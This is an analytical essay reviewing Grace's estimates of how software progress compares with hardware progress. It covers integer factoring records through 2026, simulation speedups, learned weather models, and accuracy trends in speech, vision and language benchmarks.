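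Factoring records were still well short of 287 digits in 2020. By the formula, RSA-250 was only six times harder than RSA-768. Boudot and colleagues' figures imply that RSA-768 took about 1,500 core-years and that RSA-250 took less than twice as many, although on faster cores. A 287-digit number would have taken roughly 80,000 core-years with the software and processors of 2020.

However, the formula alone does not predict a slowdown. Each additional digit added about 16 percent to the work at 116 digits but only ten percent at 232, so a steady gain in digits should have become easier to maintain if computing had kept growing a hundredfold per decade. The slowdown came mostly from a change in how much computing people were willing to spend. The contest and its prizes had ended in 2007. Grace had assumed stable effort, but the factoring records depended on effort that kept growing.

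### A test on identical processors

Boudot and colleagues thought they could learn very little about software by comparing RSA-240 with RSA-768, because the two records were ten years apart. They made a better comparison using a related problem, the discrete logarithm. The task is to find the exponent *x*, given a prime *p*, a number *g* and the remainder when *g*ˣ is divided by *p*. The Diffie–Hellman method of agreeing on secret keys depends on the difficulty of this problem, and a variant of the number field sieve is the best known attack on it for large primes.

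The previous record, set in 2016, was for a 768-bit prime, and collecting its relations took about 4,000 core-years. Boudot and colleagues solved the problem for a 795-bit prime, which is 2.25 times harder by the cost formula. They also timed their program on the same processor model used in 2016. On those processors, collecting the relations for the harder problem would have taken only about 3,100 core-years.

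If collecting relations became harder in proportion to the problem as a whole, the software became 2.9 times more efficient in about three years, doubling roughly every two years. That is slower than Grace's estimate for integer programming but within the range for SAT solvers. The estimate covers only one stage of two computations by different teams. A team can also reduce or increase the computation in that stage by leaving more or less work for the equation-solving stage.

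Boudot and colleagues achieved the gain without a new algorithm. They built tools to predict the running time for different settings before committing to any, and they used some tricks that specialists had known for years. They also showed that a list of records can mislead. The 768-bit discrete logarithm record came seven years after RSA-768 and took 3.5 times as many core-years, which encouraged the belief that discrete logarithms are much harder than factoring. When they solved both problems at the same size, with the same software and comparable hardware, the discrete logarithm took 3.3 times as much computing. Although close to 3.3, the earlier ratio of 3.5 understated the difference in work between the two 768-bit records, because the later one ran on faster cores.

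### The records of September 2026

RSA-250 remained the factoring record for more than six years, until Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the RSA-250 team, estimated in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that RSA-260 should take about three times as much computing as RSA-250, or roughly 8,000 core-years. Lu used GPUs instead and needed about 4,900 GPU-days, or a little over 13 GPU-years, according to kjfriedo in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. The computing was worth about $414,000, and the main run took two weeks.

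The algorithm was still the number field sieve, in a heavily modified version of the open-source program that had factored RSA-240 and RSA-250. Lu moved the expensive stages to GPUs, with help from Cognition's AI coding agents, which wrote and optimized code and tuned the settings. Lu estimated that this made sieving about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known method. It is hard to say how much of that saving came from software, because GPUs are hardware but can't be used for sieving until someone rewrites the program for them. Older integer programming solvers were similarly unable to use extra processor cores.

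Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis factored the 270-digit RSA-896 with Anthropic's AI model Claude and published the two primes in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, ran the job on idle GPUs. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks such records, reports that RSA-270, which is one bit shorter than RSA-896, was also factored this year, and attributes all three results to faster engineering rather than new mathematics.

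The record grew by more digits in one month than between 2009 and 2020. At the pace of those earlier years, it would have reached about 261 or 262 digits by September 2026, so RSA-896 was factored about five years early. It was still 54 digits short of the 324 on Grace's line. Factoring a 324-digit number would have taken around 280 times as much work as RSA-260 and cost more than $100 million at Lu's prices. Nobody was likely to pay that, since the contest had ended nineteen years before.

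None of this makes it feasible to factor ordinary RSA keys. *New RSA number factored* estimates that a 2,048-bit key would take roughly ten billion times as much effort as RSA-260, and *Is RSA broken?* calculates that it would be 35 billion times harder than RSA-896. Keys of 1,024 bits, which some old systems still use, are much closer to being factored. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026, AI agents from Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to factor these keys and to forge their signatures.

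AI has also advanced the theory. The cost formula for the number field sieve rests on unproven assumptions, although the sieve behaves as if they were true. Later in November, Google's AI system Cogentic proved that a different algorithm can factor any whole number in time of the same general form, with a cube root of ln *N* in the exponent. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* that the best proven result until then, from 1992, had a square root there. The new proof does not speed up record attempts, because the number field sieve already runs in time of this form in practice.

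On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, so it isn't publicly known whether factoring is involved. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Four days earlier, *Is RSA broken?* still listed RSA-2048 as unbroken.

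### Fusion plasmas and tiny magnets

Grace's evidence on physics simulation is much thinner. It comes from *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation*, a 2004 report by David Keyes and colleagues. A chart in the report plots the effective speed of magnetic fusion simulations, in billions of arithmetic operations per second. In magnetic fusion, researchers try to confine a gas with magnetic fields while it gets hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. If a new simulation method gets the same answer with a tenth of the arithmetic, its effective speed is ten times higher, even on the same machine.

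One straight line on the chart shows the improvement in hardware. The other lines seem to show gains from better methods in several applications. Effective speed rose exponentially, and Grace judged that the methods had contributed about as much as the hardware. But the chart came with little explanation. In physics, a faster method often solves simplified equations, for example by averaging out a motion too quick to matter. Specialists would have to judge whether it still gets "the same answer", and they can't do that from the chart alone.

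Keyes and colleagues also made a more dramatic claim, about simulations of model spin systems. They wrote that between 1970 and 1995, faster computers would have improved performance by three orders of magnitude, while theoretical insights and better algorithms added another seven. That is ten doublings from hardware and 23 from software, or one software doubling every thirteen months. The software contribution would be 230 percent of the hardware contribution, far outside Grace's general range.

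The hardware figure looks low. At PCAST's rate, computers would have become about 100,000 times faster in 25 years, which is five orders of magnitude. If Keyes and colleagues got their seven orders for software by subtracting three for hardware from a total of ten, subtracting five instead would leave software with five, the same as hardware.

Spin systems also show how an algorithm can gain so much. The simplest is a grid of tiny magnets that point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbors. A basic Monte Carlo program picks one magnet at a time and decides, partly at random, whether to flip it. Near the critical temperature, where the whole grid begins to line up, large blocks of magnets point the same way, and flipping a block one magnet at a time is very slow. The number of passes over the grid grows roughly with the square of its width. In the late 1980s physicists found ways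 to flip whole blocks at once, which takes only a few passes. This cuts the work by a factor of around a million on a grid 1,000 magnets wide, but by perhaps a hundred on a grid ten magnets wide, and it saves very little far from the critical temperature.

A claim of seven orders of magnitude could therefore be accurate for a large grid at the critical temperature but far too high for most other simulations, even of the same magnets. That temperature is a fair example because physicists care about it, but it is also where the old method performed worst.

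People who write reports to win funding have good reason to choose such cases. If nine simulation programs gain nothing from a decade of research and a tenth becomes a thousand times faster, the tenth will appear in the report, although the typical gain was zero. The writers can also choose the starting year and the old program, as Marques-Silva could for SAT, and they may combine improvements that never helped the same simulation. Readers can trust that large gains happened somewhere, but they can't tell how common such gains were without a list of the programs left out.

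### Learned simulators

Since then, many researchers have tried to speed up simulation with machine learning. They train a neural network on examples of how a fluid or the atmosphere behaves, and the network predicts the next state directly instead of solving the equations step by step. Training takes a lot of computation, but each prediction afterwards can take very little, and papers often report large speedups over standard methods.

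McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, checked those reports that dealt with equations describing fluids. Of the 76 articles that claimed a network outperformed a standard numerical method, 60 (79 percent) had used a weak baseline. A baseline can be weak because better standard methods exist for the problem, or because the standard program computes a much more accurate answer than the network.

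A method can appear much faster only because it is less accurate. Suppose a standard method works on a two-dimensional grid, and its error falls to a quarter when the grid is made twice as fine. The finer grid has four times as many points and usually needs twice as many time steps, so it takes eight times as much computing. At that rate, accepting ten times the error cuts the computing to about a thirtieth. A network that is thirty times faster with ten times the error is therefore no better than the standard method on a coarser grid.

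The 2004 fusion chart raises the same doubts about the old programs and the accuracy of the new ones. McGreivy and Hakim also found widespread reporting biases, including publishing favorable results and leaving out unfavorable ones, much as someone writing a funding report would. Most of the 76 articles were presumably not appeals for money, so simply wanting to publish a success seems to be enough to distort the record. McGreivy and Hakim could count how many of the published claims had this problem, but nobody has done so for the simulations behind the 2004 chart. Their count means that the articles failed to show that the 60 networks were faster than the best standard methods, not that the networks were slower.

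Weather forecasting provides better evidence. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a learned model called AIFS alongside its physics-based model in February 2025, and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration put learned global models into operation that December. The European center's physics-based model was already one of the best in the world, so AIFS is being compared with a strong baseline. Forecasts are also made before the weather happens, which makes the forecasting record more like one of Grace's competitions than a history written afterwards.

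The center says that AIFS uses about a thousand times less energy per forecast and is more accurate on many measures. Part of the saving comes from a coarser grid. When AIFS went into operation, its grid points were about 31 kilometers apart, compared with 9 kilometers for the physics-based model. That difference cuts the number of points about twelvefold, and the longer time steps that a coarser grid allows bring the saving to about fortyfold. The lost detail may not matter for forecasting large pressure systems, but it probably will for predicting a local storm.

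AIFS also still depends on physics-based simulation. Its developers trained it on decades of past weather, which other scientists had reconstructed by fitting a physics-based model to observations. Each new forecast starts from an estimate of the current weather made in a similar way. The thousandfold figure excludes the computing used for the reconstruction, the starting estimates and the training.

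## Accuracy benchmarks and expert impressions in machine learning

Machine learning had the most pessimistic entry in Grace's 2013 survey, though it later produced AlphaGo and the learned weather models. A machine-learning program learns rules from examples, such as transcribed recordings or labeled photographs. Researchers measure progress mainly by accuracy on a fixed set of test examples, and they rarely hold the hardware constant. Grace therefore did not estimate software's share of the progress, and relied on published scores and the impressions of a few experts.

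### Scores for speech, text and images

The longest record was for speech recognition. Its usual measure, the word error rate, is the number of words that a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. Grace reprinted a chart of error rates from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had tested speech recognizers for about two decades.

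Grace had less data on text. For parsers, which work out the grammatical structure of sentences, Grace listed reported accuracies of 60 to 77 percent in 1989, 90 percent in 1992 and 93.2 percent in 2008. The recent figures came from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who warned that they were not directly comparable and that researchers might be overfitting to a few collections of text. For translation, Grace had NIST's scores for groups that took part in both its 2008 and 2009 evaluations. Most groups improved, but two years of scores can't show whether progress was slowing.

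For images, Grace had error rates from government evaluations of face recognition and results from the PASCAL Visual Object Classes challenge. In this yearly contest, programs had to judge whether a photograph contained an object, such as a bicycle, or locate the object in the photograph. Some later programs also ran on earlier years' images, so their scores can be compared with earlier ones. Progress in locating objects was slow in 2011, and some scores fell.

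Grace judged that various forms of machine learning had made "steeply diminishing progress in percentage accuracy over recent decades", although progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up. The report's conclusion repeats the point about diminishing progress but omits the recent speedup in vision.

### Davis's plateaus and Moore's floor

Two experts shared this view. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote in 2012 that, with important exceptions, the best software for vision and language tended to level off "considerably below human abilities" and then improve extremely slowly.

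Davis explained the pattern in an email to Chris Hallquist, who was helping Grace collect information. A trivial method often does fairly well. For example, a program that matches every pronoun with the most recent noun it could refer to is right 75 or 80 percent of the time. A moderate amount of work brings a notable improvement, and enormous amounts of data and tuning bring somewhat more. After that, returns steadily diminish.

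One of Davis's examples was machine translation. The usual score, BLEU, measures how much a translation's wording overlaps with that of a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Davis recalled a researcher whose system had scored 0.37 when the competition had 0.35. The difference did not seem impressive until a colleague explained how hard it was to gain two hundredths. Davis also cited FRUMP, a program that a graduate student wrote in the 1970s to extract facts from newspaper stories. It was correct about 40 percent of the time, compared with about 65 percent for programs written 35 years later. Davis pointed out that these two figures came from different tests, and admitted to not tracking the numbers systematically.

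Roger Moore, a speech researcher at the University of Sheffield, said in a talk in January 2012 that progress in transcription was slowing. He thought error rates for conversational speech were approaching a floor of 20 to 50 percent.

Many speech researchers were pessimistic at the time. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) compares surveys that Moore conducted every six years from 1997, asking people at a speech recognition workshop when various things would happen. In 1997 the median respondent expected programs to transcribe as accurately as an average human transcriber by 2020. In 2009 the median answer was 2035, and 19 percent said never. In 2003, 41 percent said most speech recognizers would never abandon hidden Markov models, the statistical method that had dominated the field since the 1980s.

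The first survey's results were so negative that its organizers initially decided not to publish them, because they worried about the effect on funding agencies. Withholding negative results can make the published record too optimistic, as can the selection effect Grace warned about.

### The 2012 ImageNet result

The most important result in Grace's machine-learning chapter appears near the end, under the heading "Anecdotal Evidence on Jumps in Vision Progress". In a 2013 email to Hallquist, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for vision, called Geoffrey Hinton's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest the "recent defining moment in computer vision". Hinton's team had an error rate of 15 percent when everyone else had 25 percent, and LeCun said the whole field was stunned.

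LeCun also explained that the team had used a convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns everywhere in an image. He had worked on such networks for decades. The new part was a very efficient GPU implementation, which let the team train a network on a large dataset in about a week on a single machine, and spend eight months trying out improvements. As with AlphaGo's networks, old ideas became far more useful once the hardware and the code were fast enough, so subtracting the contribution of hardware, as Grace did for other domains, would not work here.

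Davis's email mentions Hinton's success too, as an example of the startling improvements that sometimes occur, though Davis thought it had happened at the PASCAL challenge.

In the ImageNet contest, a program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows, and it makes an error if none of them is right. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, the winning network in 2012, later known as AlexNet, mislabeled 16.4 percent of images. (A version with extra training data got the error down to 15.3 percent.) The best error had fallen by 2.4 points from 2010 to 2011, and it fell by 9.4 points the next year. That is four years of progress at the earlier rate, which puts AlexNet three years ahead of the trend. It is four years ahead if we measure progress by the logarithm of the error, and six if we use one divided by the error. These estimates are shaky because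 the contest was only two years old, so the earlier trend consists of two points.

Speech recognition had already made a similar jump, which Grace did not mention. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) used a neural network for part of the task and cut the error rate on a set of phone calls from 27.4 to 18.5 percent. This was below Moore's floor of 20 percent, and the paper came out the year before Moore's talk.

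### What a reader in 2013 could have concluded

A careful reader in 2013 had good reason to doubt that the plateaus would last. The same family of methods had cut error rates by about a third in both speech and vision within about a year. LeCun's explanation also suggested that the gains would continue, since GPUs were getting faster and datasets were growing. For vision, this evidence was in the report itself, which included LeCun's email.

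There were also reasons for caution. LeCun was not a neutral judge, since he was describing the success of "my good old convolutional net". One contest result does not establish a trend, and neural networks had disappointed AI researchers before. The report also contained no evidence that neural networks would help with translation or parsing. It was reasonable to conclude that the forecasts for speech and vision had become very uncertain, and that Davis's plateaus might still hold for language.

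Grace's verdict was a fair summary of the decades before 2012 but a much less useful guide to the next few years, because Grace counted the result that mattered most for those years only as an anecdote. Surveys of long-run trends usually treat a break in the trend this way at first, because there is so little data after it.

### Percentages and logarithms

The words "in percentage accuracy" matter in Grace's verdict. If a program's error rate halves every two years, from 40 percent to 20, 10 and 5, its accuracy rises from 60 percent to 80, 90 and 95. Progress in percentage accuracy slows sharply, with gains of 20 points, then 10, then 5, while the logarithm of the error falls at a steady rate.

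The right scale depends on how the program is used. If a company pays people to correct a program's mistakes, cutting the error rate from 40 to 20 percent saves four times as much work as cutting it from 10 to 5. But if a task fails whenever a single word is wrong, the last few percent matter most, as Grace argued for translation.

The results of the ImageNet contest show how much the scale can matter with real data.

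| Year | Best error rate | Gain in accuracy | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 points | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 points | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 points | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 points | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 3.1 points | 46% |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 0.6 points | 17% |

Accuracy rose by 9.4 percentage points in 2012, by far the largest gain of any year, and by 3.1 points in 2015, but the 2015 gain removed a larger share of the remaining errors. By then the programs had passed the better of two human annotators, whose error rate was 5.1 percent according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. Progress in 2016 looks slow on both measures, perhaps partly because some of the remaining "errors" were mistakes in the labels.

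Some of Grace's data look different on a logarithmic scale. The face recognition evaluations measured how often a program failed to match two photographs of the same person when its threshold was strict enough to accept only one in a thousand pairs of different people. The best programs failed 54 percent of the time in 1997, 20 percent in 2002 and about 1 percent in 2006. Accuracy gains slowed from about seven percentage points a year to five, but the error rate halved between one and two times in the first five years and more than four times in the next four. Better photographs account for some of this, but "steeply diminishing" still poorly describes a field whose error rate fell by 95 percent in four years.

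Progress in parsing slowed on both scales. The error rate more than halved between 1989 and 1992, from 23 percent at best to 10 percent, and then took sixteen years to fall to 6.8 percent. If the figures are at all comparable, Davis was right about parsing up to then.

### Conversational speech after 2012

Moore's error floor of 20 to 50 percent did not hold for phone conversations. The most famous test is Switchboard, a set of recorded calls in which strangers discuss an assigned topic. IBM's error rate on it was 8.0 percent in 2015, and Microsoft's was 6.3 percent in 2016. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) then reported that Microsoft's latest system had reached 5.8 percent, matching professional transcribers.

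To measure human performance, Xiong and colleagues added the test recordings to the weekly work of a company that already transcribed speech for Microsoft, without telling the transcribers that these recordings were special. The transcribers' error rate was 5.9 percent on Switchboard. On CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives, it was 11.3 percent, compared with 11.0 percent for the machine. Researchers had often quoted a human error rate of 4 percent, but Xiong and colleagues could trace that figure only to a "personal communication".

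IBM's researchers disagreed with the claim of parity in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). They reported a record low error rate of 5.5 percent on Switchboard, but argued that expert transcribers asked to do a high-quality job made fewer errors than Microsoft had found. They estimated human error at 5.1 percent on Switchboard and 6.8 percent on CallHome, where IBM's system still had an error rate of 10.3 percent.

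At error rates this low, mistakes in the test become a problem. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, had a linguist correct the reference transcripts and changed scoring rules that made little sense. One rule had split every "I'm" into "I am", so a single mistake could count twice. With these changes, the record word error rate for a research system fell from 4.3 to 2.3 percent. Two paid human transcription services scored 4.3 and 4.8 percent under the new rules. But the record system had an advantage, because most of the test speakers also appeared in its training data and it received the recordings already cut into utterances.

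In ten years, the best error rate on phone calls fell from nearly 20 percent to well under 5. Moore had changed position early. The lecture slides for *Beyond Siri* (Moore, 2015) call automatic speech recognition "effectively a solved problem" and say the open challenge is understanding why someone said something. Other researchers were less confident. When Moore and Marxer repeated the survey in 2021, the median answer for when transcription would reach human level was still 2030, though only 21 people responded and none said "never".

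### Ten million hours of speech

In *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Moore (2003) tried to calculate how much training speech a recognizer would need to stop making mistakes. He used error rates that Lori Lamel and colleagues had measured on broadcast news. Their system's error rate was 26.4 percent with 8 hours of training speech and 21.0 percent with 140 hours.

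Each doubling of the data had thus removed about 1.3 points. At that rate, removing the remaining 21 points would take sixteen more doublings, or almost ten million hours. Other measurements by the same group gave lower estimates, the lowest being 600,000 hours. For comparison, Moore estimated that a ten-year-old child has heard about 10,000 hours of speech. The conclusion was that more data would not be enough and that the field needed a method that learned more from the same data.

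IBM's 2015 neural network system had an error rate of 8.0 percent on phone calls after about 2,000 hours of training speech. For the same amount of training speech, Moore's lines give roughly 12 to 16 percent on broadcast news, which is an easier task.

Companies have since collected the data as well. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained its Whisper model on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. Alibaba's *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose speech encoder was trained on about 40 million hours, four times Moore's highest figure. The transcripts of this audio contain mistakes because other speech recognizers produced them, but Moore's highest estimates also came from machine-made transcripts.

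Error rates are still far from zero on some kinds of recordings. In OpenAI's tests, the best version of Whisper had an error rate of 2.7 percent on clear audiobook recordings and 36 percent on meetings recorded with a distant microphone. These recordings are not Lamel's broadcasts, so the results are not an exact test of the extrapolation.

*OLMoASR* (2025) tests Moore's straight line more directly. It compares versions of the same small model trained on datasets ranging from 50,000 to a million hours of speech. Moore's line predicts that twenty times more data should remove between five and six points. On short recordings the error fell by only 2.1 points, and it barely changed between 220,000 and 880,000 hours. On long recordings it fell by 0.6 points. The model may have been too small to benefit from more data. Each training run also used the same total amount of audio, so the smaller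 datasets were repeated more often.

The choice of scale affects this forecast too. The forecast assumes that each doubling removes 1.3 points, but we could assume instead that it removes a fixed share of the remaining errors. A share of about 5.4 percent fits Lamel's figures just as well, and the two curves differ by less than two tenths of a point between 8 and 140 hours. At ten million hours, the fixed-points curve predicts almost no errors, while the fixed-share curve predicts about 9 percent. Moore could not have chosen between them from the data, but only the fixed-share curve can continue indefinitely, because an error rate can't fall below zero.

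### Speech benchmarks in 2026

The best speech recognition systems now all do well on benchmarks, which makes the benchmarks less useful for comparing them. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems on 12 datasets with one set of scoring rules. The Qwen team writes that on several test sets, recognizers have reached the limit set by errors in the reference transcripts, and that models with similar public scores can differ significantly in real use.

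Some speech recognition models even reproduce errors in a benchmark's reference transcripts. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) studied recordings from the European Parliament, where roughly 3 percent of the words in the reference transcripts appear to be wrong. If a speaker says "Thank you, Mr. President" and the reference omits "Thank you", a model that transcribes the phrase correctly loses points. They found that the highest-scoring open models often matched the reference instead. When the researchers silenced a spoken number, some models still produced the number given in the reference, although it was no longer audible.

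The models usually transcribed recordings of new speakers more faithfully, so they had apparently learned to recognize the sound of the benchmark. This is a stronger form of the overfitting that Russell and Norvig suspected in parsing. A very low error rate on a public test is therefore weak evidence of an equally low error rate elsewhere.

The word error rate also gives every word the same weight. *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 systems on workplace recordings that contain file paths, commands, identification codes and similar items, which are useless if one character is wrong. The best system got 91.8 percent of these items right. But many recordings contain several, and the best system got every item right in only 68.7 percent of recordings. Word error rate was a poor predictor of how well a system did on this test.

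Moore's floor still looks about right in some conditions. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) reports an error rate of 32 percent on recordings from body-worn cameras, with noise, movement and people talking over each other. The test had only 484 words, and its system was based on Whisper, which dates from 2022, so newer models might do better. Still, Grace's warning about voice recognition has held up, because accuracy in a fixed setting improved faster than the range of settings in which the software works.

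Developers have moved on to other tasks. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes models that also track who is speaking and when, even when voices overlap, and one version can answer questions about music and background sounds. Working out what people mean, the challenge Moore chose in 2015, is now part of the same product.

### Faces, objects, translation and parsing

Neural networks transformed computer vision within a few years of Grace's report. In 2014 Ross Girshick and colleagues applied a network like AlexNet to PASCAL's detection task and beat the previous best score by over 30 percent. Charts in the Entropic Thoughts blog post *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* also show detection accuracy rising from 2012 or 2013 after years of little change. The slow progress on PASCAL in 2011 came at the end of a period in which people had refined older methods, and it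 did not show what a new method could do.

Face recognition took slightly longer. NIST found that the best programs failed to find the right person in 5 percent of database searches in 2010 and 4 percent in 2014. By 2018, after developers had switched to convolutional networks, they failed in 0.2 percent. Accuracy rose by one percentage point in the first four years and by less than four points in the next four. On a logarithmic scale, the failure rate fell more than ten times faster in the second period.

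Translation also improved greatly, but the change was only partly visible in BLEU, the usual score. When Google switched to neural networks in 2016, BLEU scores rose by only a few hundredths, but human judges found that the new system made about 60 percent fewer errors on average than the old one. A year later, the first transformer beat the best earlier BLEU score for English to German by more than two hundredths, the amount that Davis's colleague had called really hard to gain.

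Parsing changed the least. The best parsers were 93.2 percent accurate on the standard test in 2008 and about 96 percent accurate by 2019. The error rate had almost halved, which was faster progress than before but not dramatic. Parsing also became less important, because neural networks learned to translate and answer questions without a separate parser.

The outcome was clearer for Davis's example of pronouns, where he had predicted a plateau well below human ability. In 2012 he and two colleagues published a harder version of the task, the Winograd schema challenge. Its sentences, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", require some knowledge of the world to decide what "it" means. Language models passed 90 percent accuracy in 2019, so the plateau on this task lasted less than ten years. Davis and his co-writers later acknowledged in an article that the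 models had defeated the challenge, but they did not think this proved that the models had common sense.

### Constantin's survey of 2017

In 2017, the blogger Sarah Constantin looked at many of the same tasks to see how much difference deep learning had made. Constantin found clear jumps above the earlier trends in image and speech recognition, but no clear jump in strategy games. The judgment about games fits chess and the first AlphaGo better than it fits AlphaGo's successors. Machine translation was hard to judge because BLEU scores had barely changed while human ratings had gone up.

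Constantin first wrote that progress in image recognition was slowing down, then added a correction after readers pointed out that gains in accuracy have to shrink as accuracy approaches 100 percent. On a logarithmic scale, progress on ImageNet from 2010 to 2016 was roughly steady, apart from the jump in 2012. Grace had warned about this mistake four years earlier.

For language, Constantin found steady improvement but no sign that deep learning had performed above the trend. The best programs answered word analogies from the SAT, a US college entrance test, about as well as the average applicant, and none of them used deep learning. Neural networks for question answering, which appeared in 2014, were not a big improvement on the best methods of 2013. Constantin speculated that deep learning might suit sights and sounds better than symbols and concepts.

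That was a fair reading of the scores in 2017, but it was out of date within two years. In 2018 researchers began to train large transformers on a lot of ordinary text before adapting them to particular tasks. Google's BERT, released that October, raised the average score on GLUE, a collection of language tests, by more than seven points. By the middle of 2019 the best models had passed the human baseline on GLUE. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 got 65 percent of the SAT analogies right after seeing a few examples, compared with 57 percent for the average college applicant.

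Constantin and Grace both described the available scores accurately, and in both cases a new method soon changed the trend. But Grace's report already contained the 2012 ImageNet result, while Google published the transformer in June 2017, a few months after Constantin's survey. The distinction between sound and language has also faded since then, because the speech recognizers Alibaba released in 2026 use a large language model to write their transcripts.

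## Was software worth as much as hardware?

Grace's headline is that gains from software were 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. The underlying measurements are in seconds, Elo points, stones and digits, and Grace did not show how to get from them to that range. The simplest way is to convert everything to doublings:

ratio = (software doublings per year) / (hardware doublings per year)

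A ratio of 0.5 corresponds to Grace's 50 percent and a ratio of 1 to 100 percent. The ratio compares software's contribution with hardware's, not with total progress. If hardware supplied half of the progress, as Grace thought it had in chess and Go, the ratio is 1. If the ratio is 0.5, software supplied a third of the progress.

### The headline in doublings

Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias in 2013 that computer hardware was about a million times cheaper than four decades earlier. That is about twenty doublings in forty years, so one doubling every two years is a reasonable rate for hardware.

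A SAT solver that needs 19 percent less time each year gets 1.23 times faster (1/0.81), which is 0.30 doublings. Dividing by hardware's 0.5 doublings a year gives a ratio of about 0.6. In the conclusion, Grace rounds the SAT rate to ten percent a year, which gives a ratio of only 0.3. Integer programming solvers that double in speed every year have a ratio of 2.

Some sources give total speedups for software and hardware over the same period. The number of years then cancels out, so the ratio is ln(software speedup) / ln(hardware speedup).

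| Comparison | Software | Hardware | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, rate in Grace's conclusion | 10% less time a year | Doubling every two years (assumed) | 0.3 |
| SAT, repeated competition formulas, 2007–2011 | 19% less time a year | Doubling every two years (assumed) | 0.6 |
| CPLEX, version by version, 1991–2007 | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years (assumed) | 2.0 |
| CPLEX, oldest against newest, 1991–2007 | 68-fold | Doubling every two years (assumed) | 0.8 |
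| A class of linear programs, before 2004 | 3,300-fold | 1,600-fold | 1.1 |
| Grötschel's production plan, 1988–2003 | 43,000-fold | 1,000-fold | 1.5 |
| Spin systems, 1970–1995 | 10-million-fold | 1,000-fold | 2.3 |
| Linear programming solvers, about 2001–2020 | 9-fold | 20-fold | 0.7 |
| Integer programming solvers, about 2001–2020 | 50-fold | 20-fold | 1.3 |

Six of the nine comparisons use figures from Grace's report, and only one of those six, SAT at 19 percent, falls between 0.5 and 1. Grace's conclusion lists the rates for SAT, integer programming, chess and Go, and infers that algorithms and hardware contributed "roughly equally". Those four ratios are 0.3, 2, 1 and 1, so their median is 1. But the range of 50 to 100 percent excludes SAT and integer programming, where Grace had tests on equal hardware, and includes chess and Go, where "about half" was a reading of very noisy estimates.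 The headline range is a defensible guess about a typical field, but the data do not show that most fields fall within it.

The ratio also depends on who chose the example. SAT competitions give 0.3 to 0.6, while the production plan and the spin systems, which people picked afterwards to illustrate progress, give 1.5 and 2.3. However, Grace pointed out that the SAT average understates later progress, because it gives extra weight to formulas that some solver happened to finish unusually quickly in the first year.

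Bixby has since published a longer record for integer programming. According to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), it shows the commercial codes of 2019 running 3.5 million times faster than those of 1990, not counting faster hardware. That is almost 22 doublings in 29 years, for a ratio of 1.5, which is slower than doubling every year.

Much of the uncertainty comes from hardware. Koch and colleagues measured a twentyfold hardware speedup over about twenty years, or one doubling every four and a half years. If we instead assumed a doubling every two years, the ratio would fall from 1.3 to 0.6 for integer programming and from 0.7 to 0.3 for linear programming. The measured rate is lower because single processor cores stopped getting faster at the old rate in the mid-2000s. Chips still improved, but largely by adding cores, which old programs could not use.

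### Hanson's explanation

Hanson was puzzled that hardware and algorithms improved at roughly the same, remarkably fast rate. Huge companies make computer hardware through closely coordinated internal research, while algorithms seemed to come from many small artisans who watch and copy each other.

Hanson considered four possible common causes of progress in hardware and algorithms. Both are digital technologies, but many other digital technologies improve more slowly. Experts in both fields use software tools, but they don't usually give the tools much credit. Better algorithms might be an unrecognized cause of better chips, though Hanson had not heard anyone describe chipmaking that way. He found it most plausible that people always have plenty of decent ideas for algorithms but lack the computing power to explore them. Faster machines let them try more ideas, some of which work.

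On 5 June he added that, alternatively, people might already know better algorithms that are not worth using on small machines. An algorithm can have a large fixed overhead and still outperform others on large problems, so programmers may adopt it only when their machines can handle problems of that size.

Running new software on old computers helps to separate these explanations. A better algorithm should keep its advantage on slow machines if researchers only needed fast ones to *find* it, but the advantage should shrink if the algorithm needs a big machine to perform well. In Fichte and colleagues' SAT test, the best new solvers solved 37 more formulas than the best old ones on the 1999 computer, and 74 more on the 2019 computer. The new solvers kept half of their advantage on the old machine, which suggests that both mechanisms were at work.

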